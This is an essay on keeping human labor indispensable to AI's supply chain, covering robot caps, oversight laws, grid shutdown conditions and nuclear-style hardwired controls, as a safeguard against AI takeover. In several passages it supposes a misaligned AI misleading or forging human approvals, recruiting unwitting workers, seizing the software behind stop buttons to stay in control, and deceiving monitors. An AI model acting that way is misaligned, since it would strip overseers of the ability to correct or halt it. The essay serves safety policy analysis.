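# Keeping humans indispensable to power plants, chip factories and data centers as an AI safety strategy

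## How AI depends on human labor, and the idea of keeping it so

AI systems run on chips that sit in data centers, draw electricity from a grid and eventually wear out. People mine the materials, repair the power plants, wire the buildings and service the factories that make the chips. Some writers on AI safety, the study of how to keep AI from doing serious harm, propose reserving part of this work for humans, even once machines could do it. They worry about misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. If such a system could not keep its hardware running without people, it would have a reason not to harm them, and people would have a way to stop it.

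A human chokepoint is a physical task that AI hardware depends on to keep running or expanding, and that only people can do or are allowed to do. Chokepoints are a proposed defense against AI takeover, in which AI systems would gain lasting control over humanity's future against its will, whether or not people survive. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse divide the risk into two parts: advanced AI might be misaligned with humanity, and it might be able to overpower humanity. Alignment research, which tries to give AI systems the goals people intend, addresses the first part. Chokepoints bear on the second, because they would limit how far an AI could get without human help, whatever its goals.

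### From the mine to the server rack

AI's supply chain starts with fuel and ore. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a 2026 debate between Ajeya Cotra of METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee. Lee gives mining as an example of work that will be hard to automate fully. A robot might do 99% of a job at a mine in Chile, he says, but somebody has to be at that mine to do the remaining 1%.

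People also build and maintain the power plants, and storms and age bring down the lines that carry the electricity. In an earlier essay for his newsletter Understanding AI, Lee listed fixing overhead power lines, repairing underground fiber-optic cable and replacing failing servers among the jobs that few if any robots had the dexterity to do.

Data centers use about 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to the IMF's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025), and the International Energy Agency expects their demand to more than double by 2030. Building new ones requires electricians, pipefitters, welders and cooling technicians. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, ranks the shortage of these workers alongside chips and power as a limit on AI's expansion. Once a center is open, technicians swap cables and remove failed hardware.

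Finally, AI needs replacement chips. Lee supposes that chip factories, known as fabs, have already automated most of their routine work. People remain because the machines sometimes break, day or night, and fixing one takes very specific knowledge.

Stopping work at a power plant would threaten an AI system immediately, because a data center that loses the grid has only its backup power. A shutdown at a chip factory would mostly prevent the system from growing, since data centers can keep using their old chips until they wear out.

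The list of tasks that need human hands will also change. Meta is testing robots that swap network cables, restart servers, reseat hardware and cut power to equipment, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026). People still supervise the delicate jobs, and the camera on Meta's inspection robot cannot tell a red indicator light from a green one, according to the technology site tbreak. Researchers at Microsoft have built a two-armed system in which one arm pushes cables aside and the other plugs a transceiver, the part that connects a cable to the network equipment, into the cleared port. None of these systems can replace a technician yet, but they are designed to do technicians' work.

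### The argument, and three ways to act on it

Set out in steps, the case for human chokepoints runs like this:

1. AI systems stop running, or stop growing, unless someone does certain physical tasks.
2. Only people do those tasks.
3. People can refuse to do them, and dead people cannot do them at all.
4. So an AI that harms people, or loses their cooperation, loses its own support.

The conclusion holds only while the second step is true. If machines take over the tasks, the AI no longer loses anything when people refuse to do them.

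The third step is also weaker than it looks, because workers can refuse to help an AI only if they know they are helping it. One reader of Understanding AI pointed out that Amazon warehouse workers already pick and pack whatever the system tells them to, so an AI controlling the software could ship goods wherever it liked without their noticing. Another noted that anyone with money can hire people remotely. Lee replied that a large factory needs permits and a big skilled workforce, and that if it were building weapons for an AI, some of those people would work out what they were making and report it. The readers and Lee could both be right, since a misaligned AI might get a good deal of ordinary maintenance from people who don't know they are working for it, but still be unable to recruit them for something flagrant. A separate question is whether an AI that knew it depended on humans would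 refrain from acting against them or just wait until it no longer needed them.

Proposals to act on the argument come in three versions, and they protect different steps of it.

The most direct approach is to reserve the work for people, so that lineworkers keep repairing lines and technicians keep replacing servers even if robots could do it. This protects the second step at the chosen sites. It requires a permanent workforce that keeps its skills, because people who have forgotten how to do a task have little to withhold, even if the task is reserved for them.

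A different approach lets machines do the work but keeps a manual override, a control that lets a person overrule or disconnect an automatic system. Operators who no longer run a plant could still shut it down. The override needs to be paired with manual fallback, which means running a plant or network by hand after its automatic control has failed or been switched off. Without that fallback, using the override might black out a city. An override preserves people's ability to refuse, but it does not make the AI need them, because a fully automated plant would keep running if every operator died, however good its manual switches were. This approach therefore helps people resist an AI while they are alive, but does much less to give it a reason not to kill them.

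The remaining version would limit the robots that could replace human workers. One form is a robot cap, a legal limit on how many robots may be produced or used. Some people would instead ban machines with human-level dexterity, and Lee has argued against letting AI control weapons or key infrastructure. A limit on robots protects the second step at every link, including those that nobody thought to reserve for humans.

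All three differ from the more familiar "human in the loop", where a person approves an AI's decisions on a screen. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organization that researches careers and global risks, Cotra said that checking everything slows the work down, but that people who stop checking have handed the AI the power to take over. An approval is also only a signal inside a computer system. A misaligned AI could mislead the person who gives it, or go ahead without it if the AI controlled the software. A human chokepoint does not depend on the AI asking for approval, because a person has to do the work. A broken cable stays broken until somebody goes out and splices it, even if the AI forges an approval, although a forged work order might get someone to make the repair.

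### Self-sufficient AI

Step two fails for good when AI becomes self-sufficient, meaning that AI systems and machines could maintain and expand themselves with no human labor. Cotra proposed the term in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), an essay in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. Her test is whether AI systems could go on making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human being dropped dead.

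Just to keep running without human labor, AI systems would have to operate robots that repair their power supply, chips and buildings. They could grow for a while by making their software more efficient, so that more copies of them fit on the same chips. To grow further, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, construct buildings for the chips and add power sources. Over longer periods, they would also need substitutes for scarce materials and protection against events such as geomagnetic storms.

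Cotra's milestone depends on deployment as well as ability. In her example, AI systems could run the whole chain if allowed to, but people have kept the construction and maintenance of power plants for themselves. If everyone then died, the AI systems might struggle to build the robots they needed before the grid failed, though she allows that they might find a way around this. This is almost exactly the first version of the strategy, but Cotra does not expect it to arise on its own. She thinks AI companies, fabs and their suppliers will race to automate as soon as they can, and doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the industry by more than a couple of years.

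In a later 2026 post in Planned Obsolescence, she splits the approach to this point into stages. A sector reaches "adequacy" when machines can just barely keep it producing without people, "parity" when removing the machines would slow it more than removing the people would, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left. In every major sector today, she writes, removing all the humans would still cut output by 100%, however much the machines contribute. A tractor multiplies what a farmer can grow, but it grows nothing without one. In these terms, a human chokepoint is meant to keep at least one indispensable part of AI production below adequacy while the rest advances. This would require a greater sacrifice as the technology improved. Before parity the rule would only forgo some convenience, but by supremacy it would be keeping people in jobs where they reduced output.

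### How long the dependence might last on its own

Cotra and Lee disagree about how long AI will depend on human labor. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and possible within five. Lee puts the chance at under 10% within twenty years, with a median of fifty years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens. Laws to keep people indispensable would have to come soon if the dependence could end within ten years, but there is little need for them if it will last fifty whatever anyone does.

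Lee bases his case on how slowly physical machines spread. Six years before the debate, he reported on Starship, a company whose sidewalk robots deliver lunches, and expected them to be everywhere soon. The robots worked and the company grew, but they are still not everywhere, and he suspects that repairs, upkeep and thin margins slowed their spread. He thinks humanoid robots are a much harder problem. They have nothing like the human hand, with its dense sense of touch, and he argues that a robot that has to return to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor will not replace a human body that works for decades. Even if a prototype had every human ability, he thinks it would take ten to twenty years to reach hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable robots. Until then, he expects firms to buy simpler machines that do 95–99% of a job and hire a person for the rest.

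Cotra thinks robots' brains are a bigger problem than their bodies, and brains are improving quickly. If an AI system became good enough to control the bodies that factories already produce, the question would be how many it needed. She also leaves open a route without humanoids, in which very capable AI directs laboratory work to develop small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doubts that such a discovery would come quickly. Cotra's forecast depends on a large rise in general intelligence, so anyone who thinks intelligence speeds up physical work only modestly should give her ten-year forecast less weight.

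They also disagree about tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers never write down. Lee imagines the entire semiconductor workforce vanishing while the machines and textbooks remain, and thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. Cotra answers that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently general AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee is unsure that replacing fab workers would be so profitable, since it might save salaries without making a fab much faster. He accepts that building more fabs would be profitable, and Cotra expects the pressure to automate to come from that, because TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the leading AI chips, cannot expand fast enough to meet the demand she foresees.

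Both named the number of humanoid robots as something to watch. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) cites a count by the market research firm IDC that makers shipped close to 25,000 in the first half of 2026, up 432% on a year earlier. The count is uncertain, since *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) quotes the head of a Chinese industry body as putting shipments from China alone at over 40,000. Lee had said that a rapid rise in numbers, even of mediocre robots, would suggest he was wrong. But IDC estimates that about 70% of the robots it counted went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and data-collection centers. The other 30%, roughly 7,500 machines, went to real work, compared with around 3,000 in all of 2025. The consultancy Gartner expects fewer than 20 companies to have humanoids in production use in manufacturing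 or supply chains through 2028. Lee's doubts about cost and repair also remain unresolved. *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* (Li, 2026) describes the next test as whether the machines can work reliably and cheaply enough to justify building so many. The growth is some evidence against Lee's timeline, but weaker evidence than the 432% increase suggests.

Manufacturing also limits how fast the number of robots can grow. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) considered a scenario in which robots suddenly become useful at the end of 2027 and demand surges. Today's supply of precision reducers, the gears between a robot's motors and its joints, would cap output at around 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière judge that new factories and more gears would make 1.5–3 million a year clearly achievable by the end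 of 2030, and 5–10 million plausible. They assume that human managers run the expansion, and they mostly leave out the effect of robots building robots. According to Luisa Rodriguez's summary of his view, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for very short AI timelines, expects superintelligent AI to make both assumptions obsolete and create a robot economy in months. Even then, months would be tight, because Denain and Rivière found that a new factory takes six to nine months to build at the fastest Chinese pace.

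### How many people it takes

AI's dependence on human labor is a matter of degree, and the danger may change well before AI is fully self-sufficient. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI population takes tens of millions of people. She stresses that she does not know the number, and wants someone to map the whole supply chain, count the people at each step and track how the total shrinks. If her guess is right, robots could not replace these workers one for one very soon, since even at 3 million robots a year, making ten million would take more than three years. But special-purpose machines could reduce the number of jobs in the meantime.

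The number of workers AI depends on matters a great deal to Cotra. Tens of millions of people in many countries are hard to deceive or coerce all at once, and a few refusals could spread. Once only thousands or hundreds are needed, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could keep the machines going for an AI that had turned against everyone else. Humans would still do every task reserved for them, but that would protect almost nobody.

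Lee doubts that the number of people needed could fall to thousands before robots can do everything, because the leftover tasks are scattered over mines, forests, telephone poles and crawl spaces around the world. He does accept that AI could tell people wearing cameras and earpieces exactly what to do a decade or more before robots could replace them. He thinks such a society would still need tens of millions of people, and hopes they would not put up with it. But these people would not need to be experts. If an AI can talk an untrained person through repairing a chip machine, today's specialists lose much of their power to refuse, even before robots can do the work.

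## What has been proposed, from robot caps to override laws

Few proposals would keep AI dependent on human labor, and the most direct ones come from readers of a newsletter. Lawmakers have mostly written oversight rules, which determine who may overrule or stop an AI system but still allow machines to do the work. The most detailed plan to limit robots is in *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, but the reasons it gives have little to do with keeping AI dependent on people.

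| Proposal | Who must do what | What stays human | Risk it addresses | Does it keep AI dependent on human labor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee's rule | Operators keep AI from controlling weapons and key infrastructure | Command of those systems | A hostile AI turning them on people | Partly |
| Ban on dexterous robots | Manufacturers stop making robots with human-level dexterity | All work that needs human hands | AI no longer needing people; lost jobs | Yes |
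| On-site operator rule | Owners keep repair robots offline, with an operator at the site | Directing repairs | An AI taking over robots remotely | Yes, but on fewer people |
| *AI 2040* robot cap | Governments limit robot production and confine robots to monitored zones | No particular task | An arms race, or a sudden one if the treaty fails | No |
| California's SB 833 | State agencies have a person approve an AI system's actions | Approval | Harmful AI decisions in critical infrastructure | No |
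| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Companies write a risk management policy | No particular task | Failures of AI-run infrastructure | No |
| EU AI Act | Developers build in a way to stop the system; users appoint overseers | Oversight and stopping | Harm to health, safety and rights | No |
| Electricity conditions | Regulators attach safety terms to large data-center connections | The decision to connect or cut off | Dangerous AI that nobody can see or interrupt | Only if the terms require manual work |

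### Keeping AI away from key infrastructure

Lee proposed his rule in the comments under his Understanding AI essay. A reader had quoted the science fiction writer Neal Asher, whose fictional AIs take power quietly because people have already let them run the communication networks and the weapons. Lee found that plausible and said the right response was to keep AI from controlling weapons and other key infrastructure, rather than to try to stop anyone from ever creating a hostile AI. He admitted that people might lack the foresight and discipline to follow this rule.

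The rule follows from his view that intelligence alone does not give an AI factories, manpower or raw materials. Unless it already ran an army, an AI would have to build one from nothing, which would take years and attract attention.

Lee did not say what counts as key infrastructure, and the boundary is hard to draw. A power grid is an obvious case, but another reader pointed out that an AI controlling Google Maps could send drivers into traffic jams, hold up deliveries or keep people away from polling places. Few people would think of a navigation app as infrastructure that needs protection from AI.

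Lee's rule also covers only who gives the orders, so human dispatchers could send robots to repair every power line in a country without breaking the rule. If the dispatchers then died, an AI that broke into the dispatch system could command the robots itself. The rule would make AI dependent on people only if the robots could not take orders from software, or if people still did the repairs.

One of Lee's critics in the comments thought the rule would sacrifice far too much productivity. He compared it to telling someone who worries about road accidents to give up cars, and argued that aligning AI with human goals would bring the same safety without that loss. But he conceded that alignment might fail, and that Lee's proposal would then deserve consideration. A country that waits to find out may by then have put AI in charge of its grid, and removing it would be much harder than keeping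 it out from the start.

### Limits on dexterous robots

Lee had listed repairing power lines, splicing cables and replacing servers as jobs that robots were too clumsy to do. One reader expected robots to become capable of this work soon, and suggested banning any that could do it. He argued that the ban would keep computers dependent on people for maintenance and would protect jobs. He also thought physical robots would be easier to regulate than software. If a rogue country built dexterous robots anyway, he thought other countries could destroy them with large, clumsy military machines, which would still be legal.

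This is the clearest proposal for a human chokepoint. Manufacturers would have to stop making a type of machine, and people would keep every task that needs hands, from mining to server maintenance. No one would have to list those tasks.

Another reader proposed a milder rule that would allow repair robots, but only under the control of an operator at the site and never over the internet. One operator could run up to ten robots, which he thought would keep the arrangement profitable. Likewise, only an officer could control police and military robots. If each robot did one worker's job, a site could manage with a tenth of its staff. AI would still depend on people, but on far fewer, and a small workforce is easier to coerce or replace.

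The reader who wanted the ban replied that any such rule has to work worldwide, against people who would profit from breaking it, so inspectors must be able to spot violations. They cannot easily tell whether a robot has a wireless connection, but can more easily see whether it has human-level dexterity. He accepted that his own rule would have a huge economic cost.

His point about inspection is good for robots limited by their hands, but weaker if Cotra is right that robots are held back more by their software than by their hardware. A robot that could barely pick up a cable during an inspection might splice one after a software update, without looking any different. A ban would then have to cover hardware that could become dexterous, including many robots already in factories. The on-site rule has a similar problem, since an operator's control panel is a safeguard only if the robot cannot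 move without it.

### The robot cap in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040* is a recommendation written as a story. In its main scenario, Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow AI research, and superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. But they keep building data centers and robots, and the economy grows extremely fast. The countries in the deal therefore confine AI-run industry to special economic zones, which they monitor much as they monitor the data centers. They also limit growth in the production of robots and computing power to fourfold a year.

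In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion H100s, a widely used AI chip. Companies want many more robots than the cap allows, so permit prices rise to around $200,000 per robot.

Eighty million robots would be about one for every two people now working in the US. The highest worldwide output of humanoids that Denain and Rivière thought plausible by the end of 2030 was 10 million a year, and at that rate it would take eight years to make 80 million. The two figures may not count the same kinds of machine, but the comparison suggests that the cap is loose by present standards. It limits growth only if the number of robots is already growing much faster than Denain and Rivière expected. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, a sympathetic post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the scenario for explaining too little about its robotics forecasts, and the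 cap's numbers are based on those forecasts.

A fourfold limit also does little to slow growth. Production that quadrupled every year for five years would end up about a thousand times larger. People would not stay indispensable for long under such a rule, and in the scenario they don't. Rodriguez and Cox report that only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, while the rest live on a dividend from the proceeds of AI.

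Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, gives two reasons for the zones in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The first is the balance of power. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, America's would be nine times larger relative to China's after ten years. America could then easily crush China, so each side would have reason to race. The second is misuse. Someone could use the technology behind a cancer cure to make a biological weapon, and monitoring the industry makes that harder to hide.

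Tom Davidson explains a further purpose in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. Under the deal, each country must be able to destroy the other's computing power if the other cheats. American data centers would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones in Canada, within America's. Each country's chips would also stop working unless the other kept sending them encrypted messages to continue. But destroying data centers would achieve little if billions of robots could quickly build new chip factories to supply new data centers. So the robots and factories must also be where the rival can destroy them. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, lists this reversibility among the plan's four principles.

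The cap is therefore a form of arms control. It could restore AI's dependence on people only through its destruction clause. If both countries destroyed their robots, AI could not expand without people to mine, build and repair, though by then most people might not have done such work for years. Davidson also doubts that either government would destroy its robots and factories, since they would make up most of the physical economy. To make the threat credible, he suggests that highly reliable AI systems could bomb the data centers of a country that broke the treaty, without human approval. That might deter governments from cheating, but it would give AI the kind of control over weapons that Lee wants to keep from it.

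Tradable permits also make it harder to use the cap to protect human chokepoints. A company that pays $200,000 for a permit will put the robot where it earns the most. If computing power is scarce, that may well be a chip factory or a data center, so the cap could lead companies to automate AI's own supply chain first and leave people with jobs such as cutting hair and repairing roofs. To keep AI dependent on people, governments would have to bar robots from particular parts of that supply chain, however much companies were willing to pay.

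Under Plan A, AI's dependence on humans is meant to be temporary. According to Alexander, once researchers are very certain that AI systems share human goals, around 2040 in the story, governments give the AIs final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while people continue to make ordinary policy. The robot cap is intended to get the world safely to that point. Countries could find it difficult to agree on a cap, because a per-person limit and one based on existing robots would favor different ones.

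Lee's rule is much closer to a human chokepoint, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes him calling the whole scenario "so implausible to me" that he did not know where to start. Lee also described a wide gap between people who think superintelligence means near-omnipotence and people like him who do not. People who share Kokotajlo's view have more reason than Lee to want a law that keeps AI dependent on humans, but less reason to think such a law would hold back a superintelligence.

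### Laws on human oversight and shutdown

Legislatures have taken up a different problem, that an AI system running a power grid or water supply might make a dangerous mistake. Their remedy is to ensure that a person can overrule it.

The 2025 text of California's SB 833 would apply to state agencies that run critical infrastructure or control access to it. If an agency used AI there, a person would have to monitor the system in real time and, in general, approve any action it proposed before it was carried out. The state would train these people, and they would assess the systems every year. As in other "human in the loop" arrangements, the system would depend on people for approval, not for physical labor. A rule for state agencies would also miss most of the supply chain, because private companies own the data centers, the chip factories and many of the power plants.

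Montana's Right to Compute Act, which became law in 2025, mainly protects people's lawful use of their own computers, which the state may restrict only narrowly and for a compelling reason. A separate clause covers critical infrastructure that AI controls. The bill as introduced would have required companies to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time, and to keep a tested plan for running the facility without it. The final law replaced these requirements with a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of published standards, such as those of the US standards agency NIST, so a company could comply by writing a document.

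Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it safely with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. Organizations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. High-risk systems include AI that serves as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027.

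"Safety component" is a narrow term. It covers an AI that monitors water pressure to prevent an accident, but might not cover one that decides which power line a crew should repair next. The Act also does not require the stop button to work independently of the AI's own software, so a button on a screen could satisfy the text. That may be enough for the accidents lawmakers had in mind, such as a faulty sensor or a bad prediction, but the button could fail against a misaligned AI that had taken over the computer behind the screen to stay in control.

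Two proposals from 2026 deal with shutdown more directly. One is a UK amendment on shutting down data centers, and the other is the AI Kill Switch Act, proposed in the US in July. A power to shut down AI is a backstop for when oversight fails. Like any override, it does not make AI depend on people. Officials also have to know which building to turn off, and their order may never arrive if it goes out over a network that the AI controls.

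### Conditions on electricity connections

Regulators could also use the electricity supply to make a shutdown possible. Someone can copy an AI model in minutes and smuggle chips across a border, but a data center that draws hundreds of megawatts needs land, transformers and a connection that a utility has to approve. Before a very large data center got its power, regulators could require its owner to disclose its main customers and whether the facility would train or run the most advanced AI, let auditors check the answers, and show that somebody could cut off the power in an emergency.

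A specialist agency, not the grid engineers, would judge whether an AI model was safe. The utility would act on the agency's certificate, much as utilities now wait for an inspector to approve a building's wiring before they turn on the power.

Governments already attach conditions of this kind for other reasons. Ireland requires new data centers to provide their own generating capacity, and Singapore makes developers apply for a limited amount of data-center capacity. Hydro-Québec, the Canadian province's public utility, has a special rate for cryptocurrency miners that lets it make them cut their demand to 5% of their recent peak on two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. Different charges apply to customers who asked for power for another purpose but are found to be mining within five years. The mining rate is a close precedent because it treats one use of computers differently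 from others and lets the utility interrupt it.

Grid operators can also act fast. In February 2021 the Texas operator, ERCOT, cut off about 10,500 megawatts of demand at the peak of an emergency to save the rest of the system. Kazakhstan's state electricity company has cut off cryptocurrency miners when the grid was short of power.

The argument for using electricity as a safety control is that it would probably fail for different reasons than the safeguards inside an AI company. Competitive pressure might lead a company to weaken its own tests, and a misaligned AI might deceive the company's monitoring software, but neither would directly affect a breaker at a substation. Under the conditions, governments would also know in advance where the largest AI systems were, instead of having to find out during a crisis.

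But many data centers have diesel generators and batteries, and some now build their own gas plants. A disconnection order would have little effect on these sites unless the conditions also covered private power. An AI company could also split its work among several sites or move it abroad. Cutting off a building might take down a hospital's records along with a dangerous model, so officials would need to know in advance what else was running there, and might hesitate even then. Disconnection would work best against a few huge, visible sites in a country with a functioning regulator, and least well if dangerous AI comes to run on little computing power.

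It also depends on people controlling the grid. If AI runs the substations, people would have to ask an AI system to cut off a data center's power. Lee's rule would therefore have to be in place first, or at least cover the equipment that supplies the data centers.

Most of these conditions would give people a veto without changing how much AI needs their labor. A regulator could increase that need by requiring staff to close a data center's breakers by hand before it can restart after losing power. An AI that got rid of the staff would then risk losing the site for good at the next outage. The rule would cost little because data centers rarely lose all their power. But rare outages would also weaken it, since a site with good backup might run for years without needing anyone to restart it.

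### The physical tasks that no proposal covers

A ban on dexterous robots would protect all manual work at once. Without one, almost none of the physical work that AI depends on is protected. The laws cover approving, monitoring and stopping, but none requires that people mine quartz, repair power lines, splice cables or replace failed servers.

Chip factories are the most surprising gap in the proposals if, as Lee believes, their workers' know-how would be hard to replace. In his debate with Cotra, Lee describes thousands of people in Taiwan who each know something very specific, such as the settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. No proposal would require those people to stay, or bar their employer from training an AI on what they know. Cotra thinks such training is one way AI could overcome this obstacle. *AI 2040* limits how much computing power the factories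 produce, but would still allow robots to do all the work inside them.

Nobody has proposed reserving robot repair for humans either. The on-site operator rule covers robots that repair other things. If Lee is right that worn-out joints will be one of the main obstacles to a large robot workforce, then every other task that robots take over will depend on the people who replace those joints. Keeping that work human would mean restricting automation in one trade, while a general ban would have to cover thousands. But robot repair would be an obvious target for automation, since a robot company would save money by having its robots repair each other.

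Fuel delivery is a smaller example. Electricity conditions could limit how many generators a data center has, but not who drives the tanker that refuels them. During a long blackout, a human driver could decide whether the site stayed on. Switching to a self-driving truck would take that decision away from the driver without breaking any of the rules above.

Cotra comes closest to filling the gap with her example of a world in which only people build and maintain power plants, but she did not present it as a policy. To make it one, a legislature would have to list the reserved tasks, say who may do them and keep enough people in practice.

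## Manual controls that software cannot block: the nuclear plant example

Nuclear engineers have worked for decades on stop buttons that do not depend on a computer, because they must be able to shut down a reactor even when its computers have failed. The most dependable solution is a hardwired control, a switch connected to the equipment by its own wiring, with no software in between. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, has rules on how separate a manual control must be from the computers it backs up. These rules are much more specific than the AI laws described above, but even they do not require a hardwired switch.

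### Two paths to the same breakers

In a pressurized water reactor, the most common type, electromagnets hold control rods above the core. When the magnets lose power, the rods fall in and absorb the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction. An emergency shutdown therefore requires only opening the circuit breakers that feed the magnets.

On the automatic path, sensors measure conditions such as pressure and temperature, and digital logic sends a signal that opens the breakers if a reading crosses a set limit. On the manual path, an operator sees a problem on the control room displays and turns a switch, which opens the same breakers through its own wires.

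| Step | Automatic path | Manual path | Do the paths share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the problem | Sensors | Displays, which also depend on sensors | Possibly |
| Deciding to shut down | Digital logic | The operator | No |
| Sending the command | The computer's output | The switch and its wires | Not if the switch connects after the computer |
| Cutting the power | Breakers | Breakers | Yes |
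| Stopping the reaction | Control rods | Control rods | Yes |

Whether the switch works when the computer fails depends on where its wires join the automatic path. If they run to the computer's input, a frozen computer will not relay the operator's shutdown command. NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which guides the staff who review digital control systems, therefore calls for manual controls to connect downstream of any equipment that the computer failure could affect. NRC's *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions* (2008), a draft guide, recommends that the manual and automatic paths share as little equipment as possible, preferably only the final actuation devices (here, the breakers) and the equipment those devices operate. The NRC (2010) issued the revised guide eighteen months later.

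Stuck breakers, or rods that jam on their way into the core, could still block both paths. A less obvious risk is a priority module, which selects the command that equipment follows when two systems send it different ones. NRC reviewers check that the module always puts safety commands first. But if the module runs on software, a switch that bypasses the main computer still depends on the smaller computer in the module.

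In case the control rods jam, the regulations require a second system that controls the reaction using a different principle. Boiling water reactors, for example, can pump in water containing boron, which absorbs neutrons as the rods do.

Shutdown is unusually easy to protect because it only requires cutting the power, which drops the control rods. Cooling the core is harder, because the fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, and removing that heat takes working pumps, valves and electricity. An operator's switch can start a pump but cannot keep it supplied. Disconnecting a data center is like dropping the rods, since the equipment stops when the power does. Running a power plant by hand is more like cooling the core, because it depends on much more than a good switch.

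### Why digital controls needed a separate backup

Manual shutdown is older than digital control. In 1973 a guide from the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, advised all types of nuclear power plants on how to meet an engineering standard that required a manual way to start each protective action. Computers created the new danger that the manual and automatic controls might fail together.

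Plants have several redundant safety channels, so that one broken part cannot prevent a shutdown. But if every channel runs the same program, they all have the same bugs, and the conditions that trigger a bug in one are likely to trigger it in the rest. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several supposedly independent safeguards at once. Regulators had less reason to worry about analog equipment, which has no software and cannot combine as many functions in one system, as Dorman (2022) explained to the NRC's commissioners in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*. Digital systems often share networks, power supplies and display stations, so a single fault could disable both the automatic shutdown and the operator's view of the plant.

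Testing alone can rarely rule out a shared defect, because NRC reviewers expect the applicant to have tried every possible combination and sequence of inputs and every path through the logic. A very simple device could be tested this thoroughly, but tests of a modern AI model would fall far short.

The NRC began receiving applications for digital protection systems in the 1970s. In 1993, its commissioners adopted a four-point policy, which appears in the NRC's *Relevant Text from the Staff Requirement Memorandum to SECY-93-087*. The first two points required applicants to look for common-cause failures and analyze what each would do during an accident. The third required a diverse backup wherever such a failure could disable a safety function. A backup was diverse if it was different enough that the same fault was unlikely to disable it too. The fourth required separate displays and controls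 in the main control room, so that operators could start the most critical safety functions by hand.

The NRC's staff wanted the policy to say that these manual controls "shall be hardwired". The commissioners made this general guidance instead, with its practicality to be judged case by case. The 2008 draft guide therefore allows manual controls to work through simple, dedicated software, as long as it differs from the main system's. This concession is reasonable if the danger is a bug, because two different programs are unlikely to contain the same one, but an intruder could break into the backup as well as the main system.

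A separate rule from 1984 covers reactors that fail to shut down automatically when they should. Engineers call this an "anticipated transient without scram", a scram being an emergency shutdown. eCFR's *Requirements for reduction of risk from anticipated transients without scram (ATWS) events*, the current text of the rule, sets different requirements for different reactors:

- Every pressurized water reactor needs separate equipment that starts the emergency water supply to its steam generators and stops the turbine.
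- Pressurized water reactors from two manufacturers, Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox, also need a second system to cut power to the rods.
- Boiling water reactors need another way to insert the rods, the boron system, and equipment that stops the pumps recirculating the coolant.

Most of this equipment is automatic, so the rule mainly provides an automatic backup. A manual control is a further layer of protection. The rule requires the rod systems and the emergency water equipment to be independent of the main system only after the sensor's output, so the main system and its backup can use the same sensors. In a review for the NRC, Raughley and Lanik concluded that the rule had reduced the risk of failed shutdowns.

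### How much an unreliable backup can help

Engineers often estimate common-cause failures with the beta-factor model. It divides a channel's failures into those that affect it alone and those that also disable its twin. The Greek letter β (beta) stands for the shared fraction. If each of two channels fails with probability Q when needed, the chance that both fail is:

βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

The first term covers shared failures, and the second covers two separate failures that happen to coincide.

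Suppose each channel fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are fully independent, both channels fail together once in a million demands. If 5% of failures are shared, those alone disable both channels 50 times in a million demands, and independent failures that happen to coincide add less than one more. The pair then fails about fifty times as often as it would if all failures were independent.

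A third identical channel would hardly help. It would almost eliminate coincidental failures, but shared failures would disable it too, so the total would stay at about 5 in 100,000. Suppose the plant instead adds an operator with a hardwired switch, and this manual path fails once in 100 demands. It fails ten times as often as either digital channel, but for different reasons. The two digital channels and the manual path would all fail together about 5 times in 10 million, a hundredfold improvement.

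Suppose 100 reactors each need one emergency shutdown a year. With two digital channels, one of the reactors would fail to shut down about once every 200 years. Adding the manual path would extend this to about once every 20,000 years. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram*, the Atomic Energy Commission set a goal in 1973 that, for a fleet of this size, works out to one failed shutdown with serious consequences outside the plant every 100,000 years. Not every failed shutdown would be that serious, so the goal is not directly comparable with the other figures, but together they show why regulators did not want to rely on identical channels.

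The improvement depends on the operator's path being truly separate. If one in ten of the shared digital failures also froze the control room displays at normal readings, the operator would do nothing, and the chance of total failure would rise to about 5 in a million. Most of the benefit would be lost even though the switch still worked.

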